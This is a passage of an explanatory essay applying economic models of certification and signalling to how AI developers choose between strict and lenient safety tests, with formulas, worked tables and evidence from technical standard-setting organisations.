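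The comparison with exams fails because making the test stricter hurts developers of safe models as much as developers of unsafe ones. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education can show ability because able workers find it easier. Here, raising strictness by 0.25 makes a fail 25 percentage points more likely for safe and unsafe models alike, so both groups of developers expect to lose the same additional amount, as they would from a fee.

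### Fees and the choice of certifier

Certifiers do charge fees, and economists have studied whether these can make the choice of test informative. *Oligopolistic Certification* (Hvide, 2009) models certifiers that compete on fees and whose tests differ in difficulty. In equilibrium, low-quality sellers choose an easy test and high-quality sellers choose a harder, more expensive one. The sellers don't pool, so buyers can learn something from a seller's choice of certifier.

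Hvide's result doesn't apply directly to the simple theory with two levels of safety, because a developer that everyone knows to be unsafe has no reason to pay for any test, however easy. Sorting between an easy test and a hard one makes more sense if some models fall between safe and unsafe, and are good enough that passing the easy test is worth paying for.

An earlier working paper, *A theory of certification with an application to the market for auditing* (2004), presents the same sorting result and tests it on Norwegian company data. If companies choose auditors as the theory predicts, those with cheaper auditors, or with auditors outside the five largest firms, should have hidden problems more often. The paper uses later falls in sales, assets or equity as signs of hidden problems, and its results support the theory. In Hvide and Heifetz's *Free-entry equilibrium in a market for certifiers*,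 certifiers choose their standards as well as their prices, and new ones can enter the market. Products of different quality again go to different certifiers, certifying a better product costs more, and the seller's net gain from certification rises with quality. They found support for these predictions in the market for MBA degrees.

These findings show that a choice of certifier can be informative, but the strictness of the test may not be the reason. In *Imperfect Certification*, Gu (2008) studied two competing certifiers with identical testing technologies. Better sellers can still, in equilibrium, choose the more expensive certifier while worse sellers choose the cheaper one. Gu concludes that large auditing firms can charge more than small ones without auditing any differently. The Norwegian results could therefore reflect sorting by price.

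In a variation on the worked example, a fee can separate safe developers from unsafe ones even on the most lenient test. A fail carries no penalty (L = 0), and the tester charges every developer in advance. At a precision of 0.25, an unsafe developer that copied a safe one on the most lenient test would get full trust 75% of the time. A fee between 0.75 and 1 would deter it, while a safe developer could still afford to pay. On a stricter test, the fee wouldn't separate them, because the audience would forgive fails and both kinds of developer would gain equally from paying.

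### Developers that design their own test

In the models so far, the developer chooses from a list of tests that differ in strictness or price. In other models, the developer designs the test itself, including its precision. A developer may be in this position when it negotiates with an outside tester about what to measure.

In Perez-Richet's model, the sender knows its quality for certain and cares only about approval. Any outcome of a separating equilibrium is also the outcome of a pooling one. If a perfect test is available, high-quality senders always get approval, because they could otherwise switch to that test and prove their quality. But some low-quality senders can get approval too. If all tests are available, both kinds of sender may choose one that passes every high-quality sender and as many low-quality ones as the receiver will tolerate.

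In Perez-Richet's model, a small change in the available tests can also cause a large change in which test senders choose. In one version, the receiver would approve without any test, and the sender chooses how precise a test to take, within limits. A high-quality sender does well with a very uninformative test, which won't change the receiver's mind, or a very precise one, which it will almost certainly pass. A moderately precise test is the worst option, since an unlucky result could lose it the approval it would have had without a test. Senders therefore choose either the least or the most precise test available. Perez-Richet notes that making slightly more precise tests available, or slightly raising the legal minimum, could move everyone from the least informative test to the most informative.

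In *Informed Information Design*, Skreta and Koessler (2022) allow for any finite number of quality levels and for several audience members who influence each other. Their designer knows the truth and can choose any rule for disclosing it. They look for "interim optimal" rules, meaning that no group of designer types could credibly propose another rule that would make all of them better off. Such a rule always exists and is always an equilibrium outcome. Under it, every type does at least as well as it would if the audience knew its type, so a safe developer does at least as well as it would if the audience fully trusted it. Full disclosure is interim optimal in many common settings, such as when a seller is trying to sell as much as possible. But a safe developer can expect to do this well only if the available tests make it possible, and they don't in Gill and Sgroi's model, where precision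 is below 1.

If the developer isn't sure about its own model, its choice of test can itself be informative. *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund, 2014) assumes that the sender has either a good or a bad hunch about quality, that its reward rises steadily with the receiver's belief, and that it can use any test for free, including a perfect one. Under the intuitive criterion, in every equilibrium, either the sender's choice of test reveals its hunch or the test reveals the true quality. The published version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (2017), derives this result with D1 instead.

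An example with invented numbers shows why developers won't all keep choosing the same imperfect test. Half of all developers are 80% sure that their model is safe, and half are only 30% sure. The audience can't tell them apart, so its starting belief is 0.55. On a perfect test, the confident developer can expect an average trust of 0.8, whatever the audience believed before. On an imperfect test that everyone takes, it can expect less, because the audience's low starting belief still affects the result, so it prefers the perfect test. The doubtful developer can expect an average trust of 0.3 whether it also switches to the perfect test or stays on the imperfect one.

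A developer's choice of test reveals its hunch about its model when developers dislike risking their reputation, for example because moderate trust already brings in most of the customers. If the audience knew how confident each developer was, neither a confident developer nor a doubtful one would want a test. But the audience doesn't know, so the confident developer has to take a test informative enough to deter the doubtful one from taking it too. Hedlund points out that the developer can then want to reveal its hunch directly, while the audience would rather not be told because the developer would stop producing evidence.

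In Hedlund's separating equilibria, unlike in the worked example with L, the audience counts a fail against the developer, because even a confident developer may be wrong. A bad enough result must leave the confident developer with less trust than the doubtful one can get at best. Otherwise the doubtful developer would copy the confident one's choice of test.

*Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund 2024) extends the analysis to more than two levels of quality. If full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff whatever belief it shared with the receiver, a sender with more favorable private information can set itself apart by choosing a more informative test. D1 then selects the way of doing so that reduces the sender's expected payoff the least.

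These developers signal through how informative the test is, and a stricter test isn't necessarily more informative. An AI developer could make a test more informative by giving outside evaluators more time and better access to the model. Doing so should appeal more to a developer that expects good results, so it is a more promising sign of confidence than a high pass mark.

Choosing a strict test isn't a completely reliable sign that a model is safe. *Signaling through tests* (Figueroa and Guadalupi, 2023) studies a firm that knows its quality and chooses how informative a public pass/fail test should be. A more informative test hurts a high-quality firm less, because that firm fails less often. But either kind of firm can benefit more from the good impression its choice of test makes, depending on the market's initial beliefs. When the low-quality firm benefits more, it has a stronger reason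 to imitate the choice. Hedlund's results also require a perfect test, which no evaluator of AI models can offer.

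## The best test when rewards rise with trust

A developer that sets its price after the test result earns more with every increase in trust. Gill and Sgroi (2012) prove that such a developer should take either the strictest test or the most lenient one. If customers know nothing about the model except the test result, the strictest test is best when their starting belief is below one half, and the most lenient when it is above.

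Unsafe developers copy whatever safe ones do, so we only need to find the test a safe developer prefers. As before, a safe model is worth 1 to a customer and an unsafe one 0. The developer therefore charges a price equal to the customer's belief that the model is safe, so its expected revenue equals the trust it expects to receive.

### What a safe developer can expect

A safe model passes with probability 1 − τ. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a pass is

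(1 − τ)μ / ((1 − τ)μ + (1 − τ − κ)(1 − μ))

The denominator simplifies to (1 − τ) − κ(1 − μ). Multiplying the belief by the probability of passing gives the first part of the developer's expected trust:

(1 − τ)²μ / ((1 − τ) − κ(1 − μ))

The pass rate is squared because it determines how often the safe developer passes and also affects how much a pass raises customers' trust.

A safe model fails with probability τ, and the belief after a fail is τμ / (τμ + (τ + κ)(1 − μ)). This denominator simplifies to τ + κ(1 − μ). Multiplying by τ and adding the two parts gives the safe developer's expected trust, R:

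R(τ) = (1 − τ)²μ / ((1 − τ) − κ(1 − μ)) + τ²μ / (τ + κ(1 − μ))

The next table applies this formula to the three tests, using a precision of 0.5 as an example. Without a test, expected trust would equal the starting belief.

| Starting belief | Strictness (τ) | Part from passing | Part from failing | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
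| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

The strictest test is clearly best for the safe developer when the audience is doubtful, even though the developer fails it half the time, while the most lenient test is best when the audience is friendly. The middle test is the worst in both cases, though with the friendly audience it is only slightly worse than the strictest (0.766 against 0.769).

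### Why the best test is at one end

Gill and Sgroi's proof shows that R is convex in strictness, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. A bowl is highest at its rim, so the best test must be at one end of the range. To prove convexity, they calculate the second derivative of each part of R:

passing: 2κ²(1 − μ)²μ / ((1 − τ) − κ(1 − μ))³

failing: 2κ²(1 − μ)²μ / (τ + κ(1 − μ))³

Both are positive, because 1 − τ is never smaller than κ.

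Convexity means that if a safe developer gains from making a test slightly stricter, it gains even more from going further. As the test gets stricter, a safe model's chance of passing falls at a steady rate, while the audience's belief that a model that passes is safe rises faster and faster. A developer that fails a strict test can also still sell at a lower price. In the table, these sales account for 0.09 of a safe developer's expected payoff of 0.59 from the strictest test with the doubtful audience.

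To find out which end is better, subtract R on the most lenient test from R on the strictest:

difference = κ(1 − κ)(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ) / ((1 − κμ)(1 − κ(1 − μ)))

Every factor except 1 − 2μ is always positive, and 1 − 2μ is positive when μ is below one half and negative when μ is above it. The strictest test is therefore better exactly when the audience initially thinks the model is more likely unsafe than safe. The two tests are equally good when the starting belief is one half.

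Passing the strictest test raises the doubtful audience's belief by 0.7 but the friendly audience's by only 0.3. A safe developer always passes the most lenient test, and passing earns it some trust because some unsafe developers fail. When most models are safe, this modest gain is better for the developer than a 50% chance of full trust.

The formula is easier to use in a different form. Let f be the share of all models that the audience expects to fail, which is τ + κ(1 − μ). As a worked step, R then becomes:

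R = μ + μκ²(1 − μ)² / (f(1 − f))

The product f(1 − f) is largest when f is one half, so the worst test for a safe developer is one that the audience expects half of models to fail. Expected trust rises as the result becomes more predictable. With the doubtful audience, only 15% of models pass the strictest test, while 35% fail the most lenient one, so the strictest test is more predictable. With the friendly audience, 35% pass the strictest test and only 15% fail the most lenient one, so the most lenient test is more predictable.

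Gill and Sgroi show that a developer without the whole range of tests to choose from should still pick the strictest or the most lenient one available. But the one-half rule may no longer be a reliable way to choose between those two. If the strictest test in the table didn't exist, the safe developer facing the doubtful audience would choose the most lenient test over the middle one, even though that audience's starting belief is only 0.3. The second form of R implies that the stricter of two equally precise tests is better if the failure rates that the audience expects on them add up to more than 1. Here they are 0.35 and 0.60, which add up to 0.95, so the lenient test is better.

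This matters for testers whose clear evidence is sometimes misleading, because neither their strictest nor their most lenient verdict is proof. Gill and Sgroi work out the threshold for such testers in their November 2008 working paper. The threshold stays at one half if the tester is as likely to find clear bad evidence about a safe model as clear good evidence about an unsafe one, and moves otherwise.

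Suppose a tester is easy to fool. It finds clearly good evidence for 60% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones, and clearly bad evidence for 10% of safe models and 45% of unsafe ones. For the rest, the evidence is inconclusive. Under the paper's formula, the threshold falls to 0.29, so a developer with a safe model prefers the lenient version of this test unless the audience is very doubtful. Many unsafe models also produce good evidence, so a pass on the strict version isn't convincing enough to be worth the risk of failing.

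A tester prone to false alarms raises the threshold instead. If it finds clear good evidence for 45% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and clear bad evidence for 25% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, the threshold rises to 0.71. Even the lenient version then fails a quarter of safe models, which makes it much less appealing.

The one-half rule also assumes that the developer cares only about average revenue. On the strictest test in the table, a safe developer facing the doubtful audience ends up with trust of either 1 or 0.18, and a company that depends on one model may not want that gamble. If the value of trust to the developer rises only with its square root, for example, the threshold at a precision of 0.5 works out to about 0.38. A starting belief of 0.4 would then call for the most lenient test.

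### How much depends on what the developer knows

A developer that knew no more than its audience would have no reason to prefer one test to another, because every test leaves the audience's average belief unchanged. On the strictest test, for example, it would expect a 15% chance of full trust and an 85% chance of trust falling to 0.18, which averages to the starting belief of 0.3. Gill and Sgroi make the same point about prices in the 2008 working paper. For a firm that shares its customers' belief, the higher price after a pass exactly offsets the lower price after a fail.

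A safe developer prefers any test to none because it knows that a pass is more likely than the audience thinks. The second form of R shows this, since the part added to μ is positive whenever precision is above zero, however strict the test is. Gill and Sgroi prove the same result for customers with different beliefs. They first suppose that the firm must aim at the same customers it would sell to without a test, and show that even then any test increases its expected revenue. Letting the firm choose its customers can only increase that revenue further.

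The result also holds for tests with more than two outcomes. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, proved that someone who knows a favorable claim is true expects other people's belief in it to rise when new evidence arrives, unless the evidence is uninformative. Their proof takes one line of Bayes' rule. If an outcome multiplies the audience's belief that the model is safe by some number, then a safe model is that many times as likely to produce the outcome as the audience expects, so outcomes that raise trust are always more likely for a safe model than the audience expects. On the most lenient test, for example, the doubtful audience expects a pass 65% of the time. A pass multiplies its belief by 1.54, and 1.54 times 65% is 100%, which is how often a safe model passes.

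The developer doesn't need to be certain about its model either. Hart and Rinott also show that an observer is optimistic in this sense if its belief lies between the audience's belief and certainty. In a worked example with two levels of safety, suppose the developer believes its model is safe with probability ν (nu), and the audience believes it is safe with probability μ. On any test, the developer's expected gain is the safe developer's gain multiplied by (ν − μ)/(1 − μ). If ν is 0.65 and μ is 0.3, the developer expects half the safe developer's gain, which puts its expected trust at 0.44 on the strictest test and 0.38 on the most lenient. It ranks the tests in the same order as a developer that is certain, as long as the audience can't infer its confidence from its choice of test.

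The same formula shows that a developer less confident than the audience expects to lose from every test. It expects the largest loss from the test that is best for a safe developer. With the doubtful audience, a developer that knows its model is unsafe can expect a trust of 0.18 on the strictest test, compared with 0.23 on the most lenient.

These results can fail when there are more than two levels of quality. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, two of them good. For AI, the states could be an unsafe model, an ordinary safe model and a safe model with an unusual design that confuses the tester. The unsafe model passes with probability 3/8, the ordinary safe one with probability 3/4 and the unusual one with probability 1/2. The audience initially believes the model is safe with probability 0.67, which rises to 0.77 after a pass and falls to 0.55 after a fail.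 On average, the developer of the ordinary safe model can expect trust of 0.71, but the developer of the unusual one can expect only 0.66. Since this is less than the initial 0.67, the second developer would rather not take the test, even though its model is safe.

So a developer with a safe model can have an honest reason to avoid a test. This is less of a problem if better results are always evidence of a better model. The developer of the best kind of model can then expect to gain from the test, but the developer of a merely adequate one may not.

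Tests also take money and time. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) examines a costly test for people who have some idea of their own quality, and concludes that fewer of them take it when it becomes more informative. This is because the least confident test-takers benefit from being grouped with more confident ones, and a more informative test takes away some of that benefit. Before learning their own quality, people would prefer that as few as possible take the test, because average pay is the same however many take it and testing adds a cost. A safe developer is therefore eager for a test because it knows its model is safe, but developers as a group don't gain any trust from testing.

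### How precision changes the stakes

The factor 1 − 2μ doesn't depend on precision, so if the full range of strictness is available, precision never changes which end of that range is better, but it does change how much the choice matters. The table shows the safe developer's expected trust at different levels of precision in a worked example.

| Precision (κ) | Most lenient, μ = 0.3 | Strictest, μ = 0.3 | Most lenient, μ = 0.7 | Strictest, μ = 0.7 |
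|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

When precision is close to zero, customers learn little from any test, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. When precision is close to 1, the strictest and most lenient tests are almost the same. With either audience, the choice matters most at a precision of about 0.7.

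Expected trust rises with precision in every column, and a safe developer benefits from a more precise test with any audience. A stricter test can hurt it, but for the doubtful audience, switching from the most lenient test to the strictest at a precision of 0.5 raises expected trust exactly as much as keeping the most lenient test and raising its precision to 0.7. Switching tests is probably easier than improving one that much.

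Choosing the wrong test hurts the developer more when the audience is doubtful. At a precision of 0.5, choosing the toughest test when the softest is best, or the reverse, lowers the safe developer's reward by 0.13 if the starting belief is 0.3, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.7. Gill and Sgroi find the same imbalance in the numerical examples of their 2008 working paper. With a low starting belief and fairly precise tests, the difference in revenue between the toughest and softest tests can exceed half the highest possible revenue.

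The difference is this large because even a precise lenient test passes many unsafe models when nearly all models are unsafe. Suppose only five in a hundred models are safe and the precision is 0.9. The most lenient test passes all five safe models, but also an average of 9.5 of the 95 unsafe ones, so a pass raises trust only to 0.34. On the strictest test, a safe model passes 90% of the time and its developer then has full trust, so the developer's expected trust is 0.90. A developer in a field with a very bad reputation therefore has a lot to gain from a strict test, if the test is precise.

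### When customers have their own information

Customers may have tried an AI model, read about it or used earlier versions. In Gill and Sgroi's full model, each customer has some private evidence about quality, so customers disagree about how good the product is. The firm knows how beliefs are distributed but must charge everyone the same price. It can set a low price that everyone accepts or a higher one that only the more optimistic customers will pay.

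The one-half rule still holds if the private evidence is weak enough, but if it is strong enough, the most lenient test is best whatever the starting belief. In that case, most customers of a safe model think highly of it before the test, so its developer has little to gain by risking a fail.

This worked example shows how strong the evidence has to be. The starting belief is 0.3 and the tests have a precision of 0.5. Each customer privately learns whether the model looks safe or unsafe, and the first column gives the probability that this impression is right. The other columns show a safe developer's expected revenue, where 1 means selling to everyone at a price of 1.

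| Accuracy of private evidence | Most lenient test | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The strictest test remains the better choice until customers' own impressions are right about 90% of the time. It has an extra advantage here because passing it convinces the sceptics. When impressions are right 80% of the time, a fifth of customers get the false impression that a safe model is unsafe. After a pass on the most lenient test, the developer does best to sell only to the other four fifths, at a price of 0.77. After a pass on the strictest test, everyone knows that the model is safe, so the developer can sell to all customers at a price of 1.

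Between weak and strong evidence, the best test can switch more than once. In one of the working paper's numerical examples, the starting belief is one half and the tester is very imprecise. As customers' information improves, the best test switches from the toughest to the softest, back to the toughest, and then to the softest again. The differences in revenue are well under 1% of the highest possible revenue, so a firm would lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong test. With more precise testers, the best test usually switches only once, from the toughest to the softest.

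Gill and Sgroi illustrate the theory with two launches. Before Windows 7 came out in 2009, information about it came first from Microsoft and then from an early preview by Paul Thurrott, a blogger known for favouring the company. A soft reviewer fits the theory here because Windows 7 resembled earlier versions that customers knew well. In 2003, the makers of the PC version of the game *Halo* invited a preview from GameSpy, a review site that had listed the original Xbox version among the most overrated games of all time. Most PC owners had not played the original, and a different developer had converted it, so they knew little about how good the PC version would be, and the theory then favours a tough reviewer.

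These cases make the idea easier to grasp, but they are weak evidence for it. Gill and Sgroi chose two launches that fit, and they don't know what customers believed or why the companies picked these reviewers. They tell nearly the same story about Windows Vista, which Thurrott also previewed, in their 2008 working paper, so Microsoft may simply have usually gone to a friendly reviewer.

It is also unclear which launch a new AI model resembles more. Customers often know a great deal about a company's earlier models, which might suggest a lenient test, but everyday use mostly shows them whether a model is useful. If dangerous behaviour is rare or requires special skills to bring out, even regular users have little private evidence about safety, and the best test still depends on the starting belief.

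### When a higher cut-off changes the precision

Everything so far assumes that the developer can change a test's strictness without changing its precision. If strictness comes from a cut-off on a score, precision falls towards zero as the cut-off moves to either extreme, so the strictest and most lenient tests are no longer attractive.

This example uses a weak test. Safe models score 60 on average and unsafe ones 50, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the averages are one standard deviation apart. Each cut-off determines the pass rates of safe and unsafe models, and these rates determine the safe developer's expected trust as before.

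| Cut-off | Precision (κ) | Expected trust, μ = 0.3 | Expected trust, μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.326 | 0.720 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.372 | 0.738 |
| 55 | 0.38 | 0.388 | 0.738 |
| 60 | 0.34 | 0.389 | 0.731 |
| 70 | 0.14 | 0.346 | 0.711 |

The best cut-off for the doubtful audience is about 57.6, or 0.76 standard deviations above the unsafe average. For the friendly audience it is about 52.4, or 0.24 standard deviations above that average. Both are moderate, so the developer should no longer go to an extreme, but it should still choose a stricter test when the audience trusts it less. If the starting belief were only 0.05, the best cut-off would be about 62.5, which is above the average score of a safe model, and about 60% of safe models would fail.

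The developer also loses less by choosing the wrong cut-off. If it faces the doubtful audience but uses the cut-off that is best for the friendly one, its expected trust drops by only 0.01, compared with 0.10 for choosing the wrong end when precision is fixed at 0.38. A cut-off of 55, where precision is highest, gives expected trust within 0.003 of the best result for each audience. With a weak test like this one, a developer that can only move the cut-off could aim for the highest precision and not worry much about strictness.

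The cut-off matters more on a better test. If unsafe models score 40 on average instead of 50, the best cut-offs are about 53 for the doubtful audience and 47 for the friendly one. A developer who uses the 47 cut-off with the doubtful audience loses about 0.05.

A developer that can choose the test's precision directly may reveal something about its model by doing so. In Figueroa and Guadalupi's model, when the market expects low quality, a good firm chooses a more informative test than a bad firm does, so the choice reveals whether a firm is good or bad. When the market expects high quality, both kinds of firm choose a moderately informative test.

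In *Does costly persuasion signal quality?*, Carroni, Ferrari and Pignataro (2025) add a cost that depends on the evidence the seller chooses to produce. In their model, a high-quality seller provides more precise information and accepts the higher cost because it can then charge more. The expense also discourages low-quality sellers from doing the same. If information is free, a high-quality seller can set itself apart only by distorting its price. A skeptical audience is therefore a reason to look for a more precise test as well as a stricter one.

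Competition can also make moderate tests attractive, even to firms that don't know how good their products are. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) studies two firms that each choose a cut-off before learning their own product's quality. Each test shows without error whether the product reaches the cut-off, and a buyer who sees both cut-offs and both results picks the product that seems better. A single firm in this position would be indifferent between tests if its revenue rose in proportion to trust, but here a firm earns revenue only if the buyer chooses its product over the rival's.

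In the only equilibrium, each firm picks its cut-off at random from the whole range of difficulty, so that its rival can't predict it. Moderate cut-offs are the most common. According to Banerjee and colleagues' formula, a firm is nearly three times as likely to pick a cut-off that about half of all products would fail as one near either extreme.

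## The best test when deployment is approved or refused

A developer whose reward rises with trust should take the strictest test or the most lenient one. A developer that needs a regulator's permission gains nothing from trust beyond the approval threshold, c, so its best choice is the most lenient test on which a pass still convinces the regulator. This test usually lies between the two extremes.

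### The most lenient test that still convinces

Suppose the starting belief μ is below c, so the regulator would refuse an untested model. A fail lowers the belief further, so the developer needs a pass, and the belief after a pass must be at least c:

(1 − τ)μ / ((1 − τ) − κ(1 − μ)) ≥ c

Multiplying by the denominator and collecting the terms in 1 − τ gives:

1 − τ ≤ cκ(1 − μ) / (c − μ)

The left side is a safe model's chance of passing. The developer wants this to be as high as possible, so it chooses the strictness at which the two sides are equal. If the right side is 1 or more, even the most lenient test convinces the regulator. The best strictness is therefore:

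τ* = max(0, 1 − cκ(1 − μ) / (c − μ))

This table is a worked example with a starting belief of 0.3 and a precision of 0.5:

| Approval threshold (c) | Best strictness (τ*) | Safe model's chance of approval | Unsafe model's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

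At a threshold of 0.5, passing the most lenient test isn't enough for approval. A developer that chose the strictest test would win approval for a safe model only half the time, compared with seven times out of eight on a test with a strictness of 0.125.

A developer that sets its own price is drawn to the extremes because a stricter test lets it charge more after a pass, and it can still sell something after a fail. Neither reason applies when a regulator only approves or refuses deployment. Once a pass is enough to convince the regulator to approve, a stricter test only makes a safe model fail more often. A slightly too lenient test is worse, because the regulator then refuses even the models that pass.

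When deployment is either approved or refused, the best test depends on precision, which it didn't when rewards rose with trust. At a threshold of 0.6, a safe model's chance of approval on the best test is 1.4 times the precision, up to a maximum of 100%. Raising the precision from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that chance from 70% to 84%. At a precision of about 0.71, the chance reaches 100% and the most lenient test is enough.

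The best test is still stricter when the audience is more doubtful, but its strictness changes gradually with the audience's starting belief. With the threshold at 0.6 and the precision at 0.5, the best strictness falls from 0.46 at a starting belief of 0.1 to 0.30 at 0.3 and 0.10 at 0.4, and it is zero from about 0.43 upwards.

The developer of an unsafe model also prefers the most lenient test on which a pass is enough for approval, because it can't deploy without one. A developer that knows no more than the regulator prefers the same test. When rewards rise with trust, an unsafe developer would rather have no test, so the theory needs a rule for which developer's preference decides the test. When deployment is either approved or refused, they all prefer the same test, so the prediction that they all take it is easier to believe. But a pass on that test often makes the regulator only just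 confident enough to approve deployment, which leaves the public with little of the benefit.

If the starting belief is already above the threshold, the regulator would approve without a test. Suppose it insists on one anyway, with a starting belief of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and a precision of 0.5. A safe model always passes the most lenient test. It may fail the strictest test, but the regulator would still approve it because a fail only lowers the belief to 0.54. The developer should avoid the middle of the range. At a strictness of 0.25, for example, a safe model fails a quarter of the time, and a fail lowers the belief to 0.44, so the regulator refuses.

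### When the threshold is uncertain

The formula assumes that the developer knows exactly how much evidence the regulator wants, but few regulators publish such a number. A test that is a little too strict lowers the developer's chance of approval by a few percentage points, while one that is a little too lenient reduces it to zero.

Suppose the starting belief is 0.3, the precision is 0.5 and the developer knows only that the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. If the developer aims for the middle of that range, it chooses a strictness of 0.30. A safe model then passes 70% of the time, but a pass satisfies the regulator only half the time, so its chance of approval is 35%. At a strictness of 0.39, a pass satisfies the regulator even if the threshold is 0.7, and the chance of approval rises to 61%. No other strictness gives a higher chance, so the developer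 should choose a test strict enough to satisfy the most demanding regulator it thinks plausible.

If the developer knows nothing about the threshold, so that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its chance of approval after a result equals the regulator's belief. Its expected chance of approval then equals its expected trust, so the strictest or the most lenient test is best after all. The two theories are therefore closer than they seem, and they differ in how much the developer knows about the threshold.

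The rule for a known threshold also works when a cut-off score sets the test's strictness. Suppose again that safe models score 60 on average and unsafe ones 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the starting belief is 0.3. The lowest convincing cut-off for a threshold of 0.6 is about 46, which 91% of safe models reach. Raising the threshold to 0.9 raises that cut-off to about 60, which only half of safe models reach.

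### Certifiers that favour the sponsor

Lerner and Tirole reached a similar rule from different assumptions. In their paper, the sponsor doesn't fully know the quality of what it offers, but the certifier learns it exactly. The certifier's verdict can still mislead users, because the certifier may care about the sponsor's profit as well as about users. Certifiers differ in how much they care about each, and the sponsor chooses among them.

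Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the model in formulas and tested some of its predictions. A user who adopts the product gets a + b + g, where a is the part of its appeal that everyone knows, b is its hidden quality and g is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes. The certifier endorses the product if a + b + g plus α times the sponsor's profit is at least zero, where α is the weight the certifier gives that profit. Users see only the endorsement. They adopt the product if its average value to them, over all the levels of hidden quality this certifier would endorse, is at least zero.

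In a worked example, a is −0.2 and b is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The sponsor makes no concessions and earns 1 if users adopt the product. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse the product if b were at least 0.2, which happens 40% of the time. But users will also follow a friendlier certifier that endorses everything with b above −0.6, because the endorsed products have an average b of 0.2, just enough to offset the a of −0.2. The sponsor chooses this certifier because it endorses 80% of the time and users would ignore an even friendlier one.

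The sponsor thus behaves like the developer that chooses τ*. It takes the most lenient judgement that still changes what users do, and some users end up with a product that is bad for them.

### Concessions and safeguards

The sponsor can also win users over by giving them more value. In the example, suppose every 0.1 of value given to users costs the sponsor 0.1 of profit. If it concedes 0.1, users will follow a certifier that endorses everything above −0.8, which covers 90% of cases. Expected profit rises from 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and no other concession does better. If the product is less appealing, with a = −0.4, the best concession is 0.2, which raises the chance of endorsement from 60% to 80% and expected profit from 0.60 to 0.64.

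Concessions substitute for strictness for a single product, because a user who gets a better deal needs less reassurance, but across products the two tend to go together. Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors of less attractive standards choose tougher certifiers and also concede more to users. Each further concession usually hurts the sponsor more than the last, so a sponsor that has already conceded a lot finds a tougher certifier less burdensome by comparison.

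A deployment safeguard, such as monitoring users, blocking dangerous requests or limiting who has access, is probably the closest an AI developer has to a concession. It reduces the harm an unsafe model could do, so the regulator can accept a lower probability that the model is safe. Suppose deploying a safe model brings society a benefit of 1 and deploying an unsafe one does harm of 9. The regulator breaks even when the probability that the model is safe is 9/(9 + 1), so its threshold is 0.9. If safeguards cut the harm to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

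With a starting belief of 0.3 and a precision of 0.5, this lets the developer lower the test's strictness from 0.475 to 0.30, which raises a safe model's chance of approval from 52.5% to 70%. The developer gains from the safeguards if they cost less than a quarter of its profit from deployment. This calculation assumes that the regulator can check that the safeguards work. If it can't, the safeguards need their own test.

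Lerner and Tirole also found that regulation can't improve on sponsors' choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive. The worked example suggests how private choices can turn out well. With the best concession, the chosen certifier has an α of 1, meaning it gives equal weight to the sponsor's profit and the users' benefit. It therefore endorses the product exactly when their sum is positive. Chiao and colleagues note that α is always 1 when the concession is a lower royalty (licence fee).

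But in this basic model, only the sponsor and the users gain or lose, and users can decline the product. An unsafe AI model could harm people who never agreed to use it. The finding is therefore a weak argument against regulating AI tests, though it is a fair warning that a rule about one part of a developer's choice can have bad effects on the rest.

According to Lerner and Tirole, a sponsor that can use its preferred certifier loses nothing by letting that certifier decide the concessions. If there are few certifiers, the sponsor has to concede more than it would like. The same could happen to an AI developer that depends on the only tester with the right expertise.

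### Evidence from standard-setting organisations

Chiao and colleagues looked for these patterns in 59 organisations that set technical standards, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. The sample included the IEEE, a large engineering body, and the W3C, which sets standards for the web. The researchers used websites, bylaws, interviews and a survey to gather data on the rules in force in October 2002.

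To measure how friendly an organisation was to sponsors, they gave it one point each for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, deciding by simple majority, and being founded after 1995. They measured the concessions it demanded of sponsors with three yes-or-no questions: whether patent holders had to license their patents at least on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, whether they had to license them for free, and whether they had to accept binding dispute resolution.

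The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier organisations tended to demand fewer concessions, as the theory predicts. Organisations that required free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. Organisations with a binding dispute resolution rule averaged 0.4, compared with 1.6 for those without one, but only five had such a rule.

They also ran an ordered logit regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher concession score change with friendliness. The coefficient was −1.13, so each extra point of friendliness cut the odds to about a third. With controls for the type of technology, it was −1.36, or about a quarter. When they entered the four features separately, the coefficients for being a special interest group (−1.85) and having only corporate members (−1.71) were clearly negative. Those for majority voting (−0.74) and a recent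 founding date (−0.66) were also negative, but not statistically significant.

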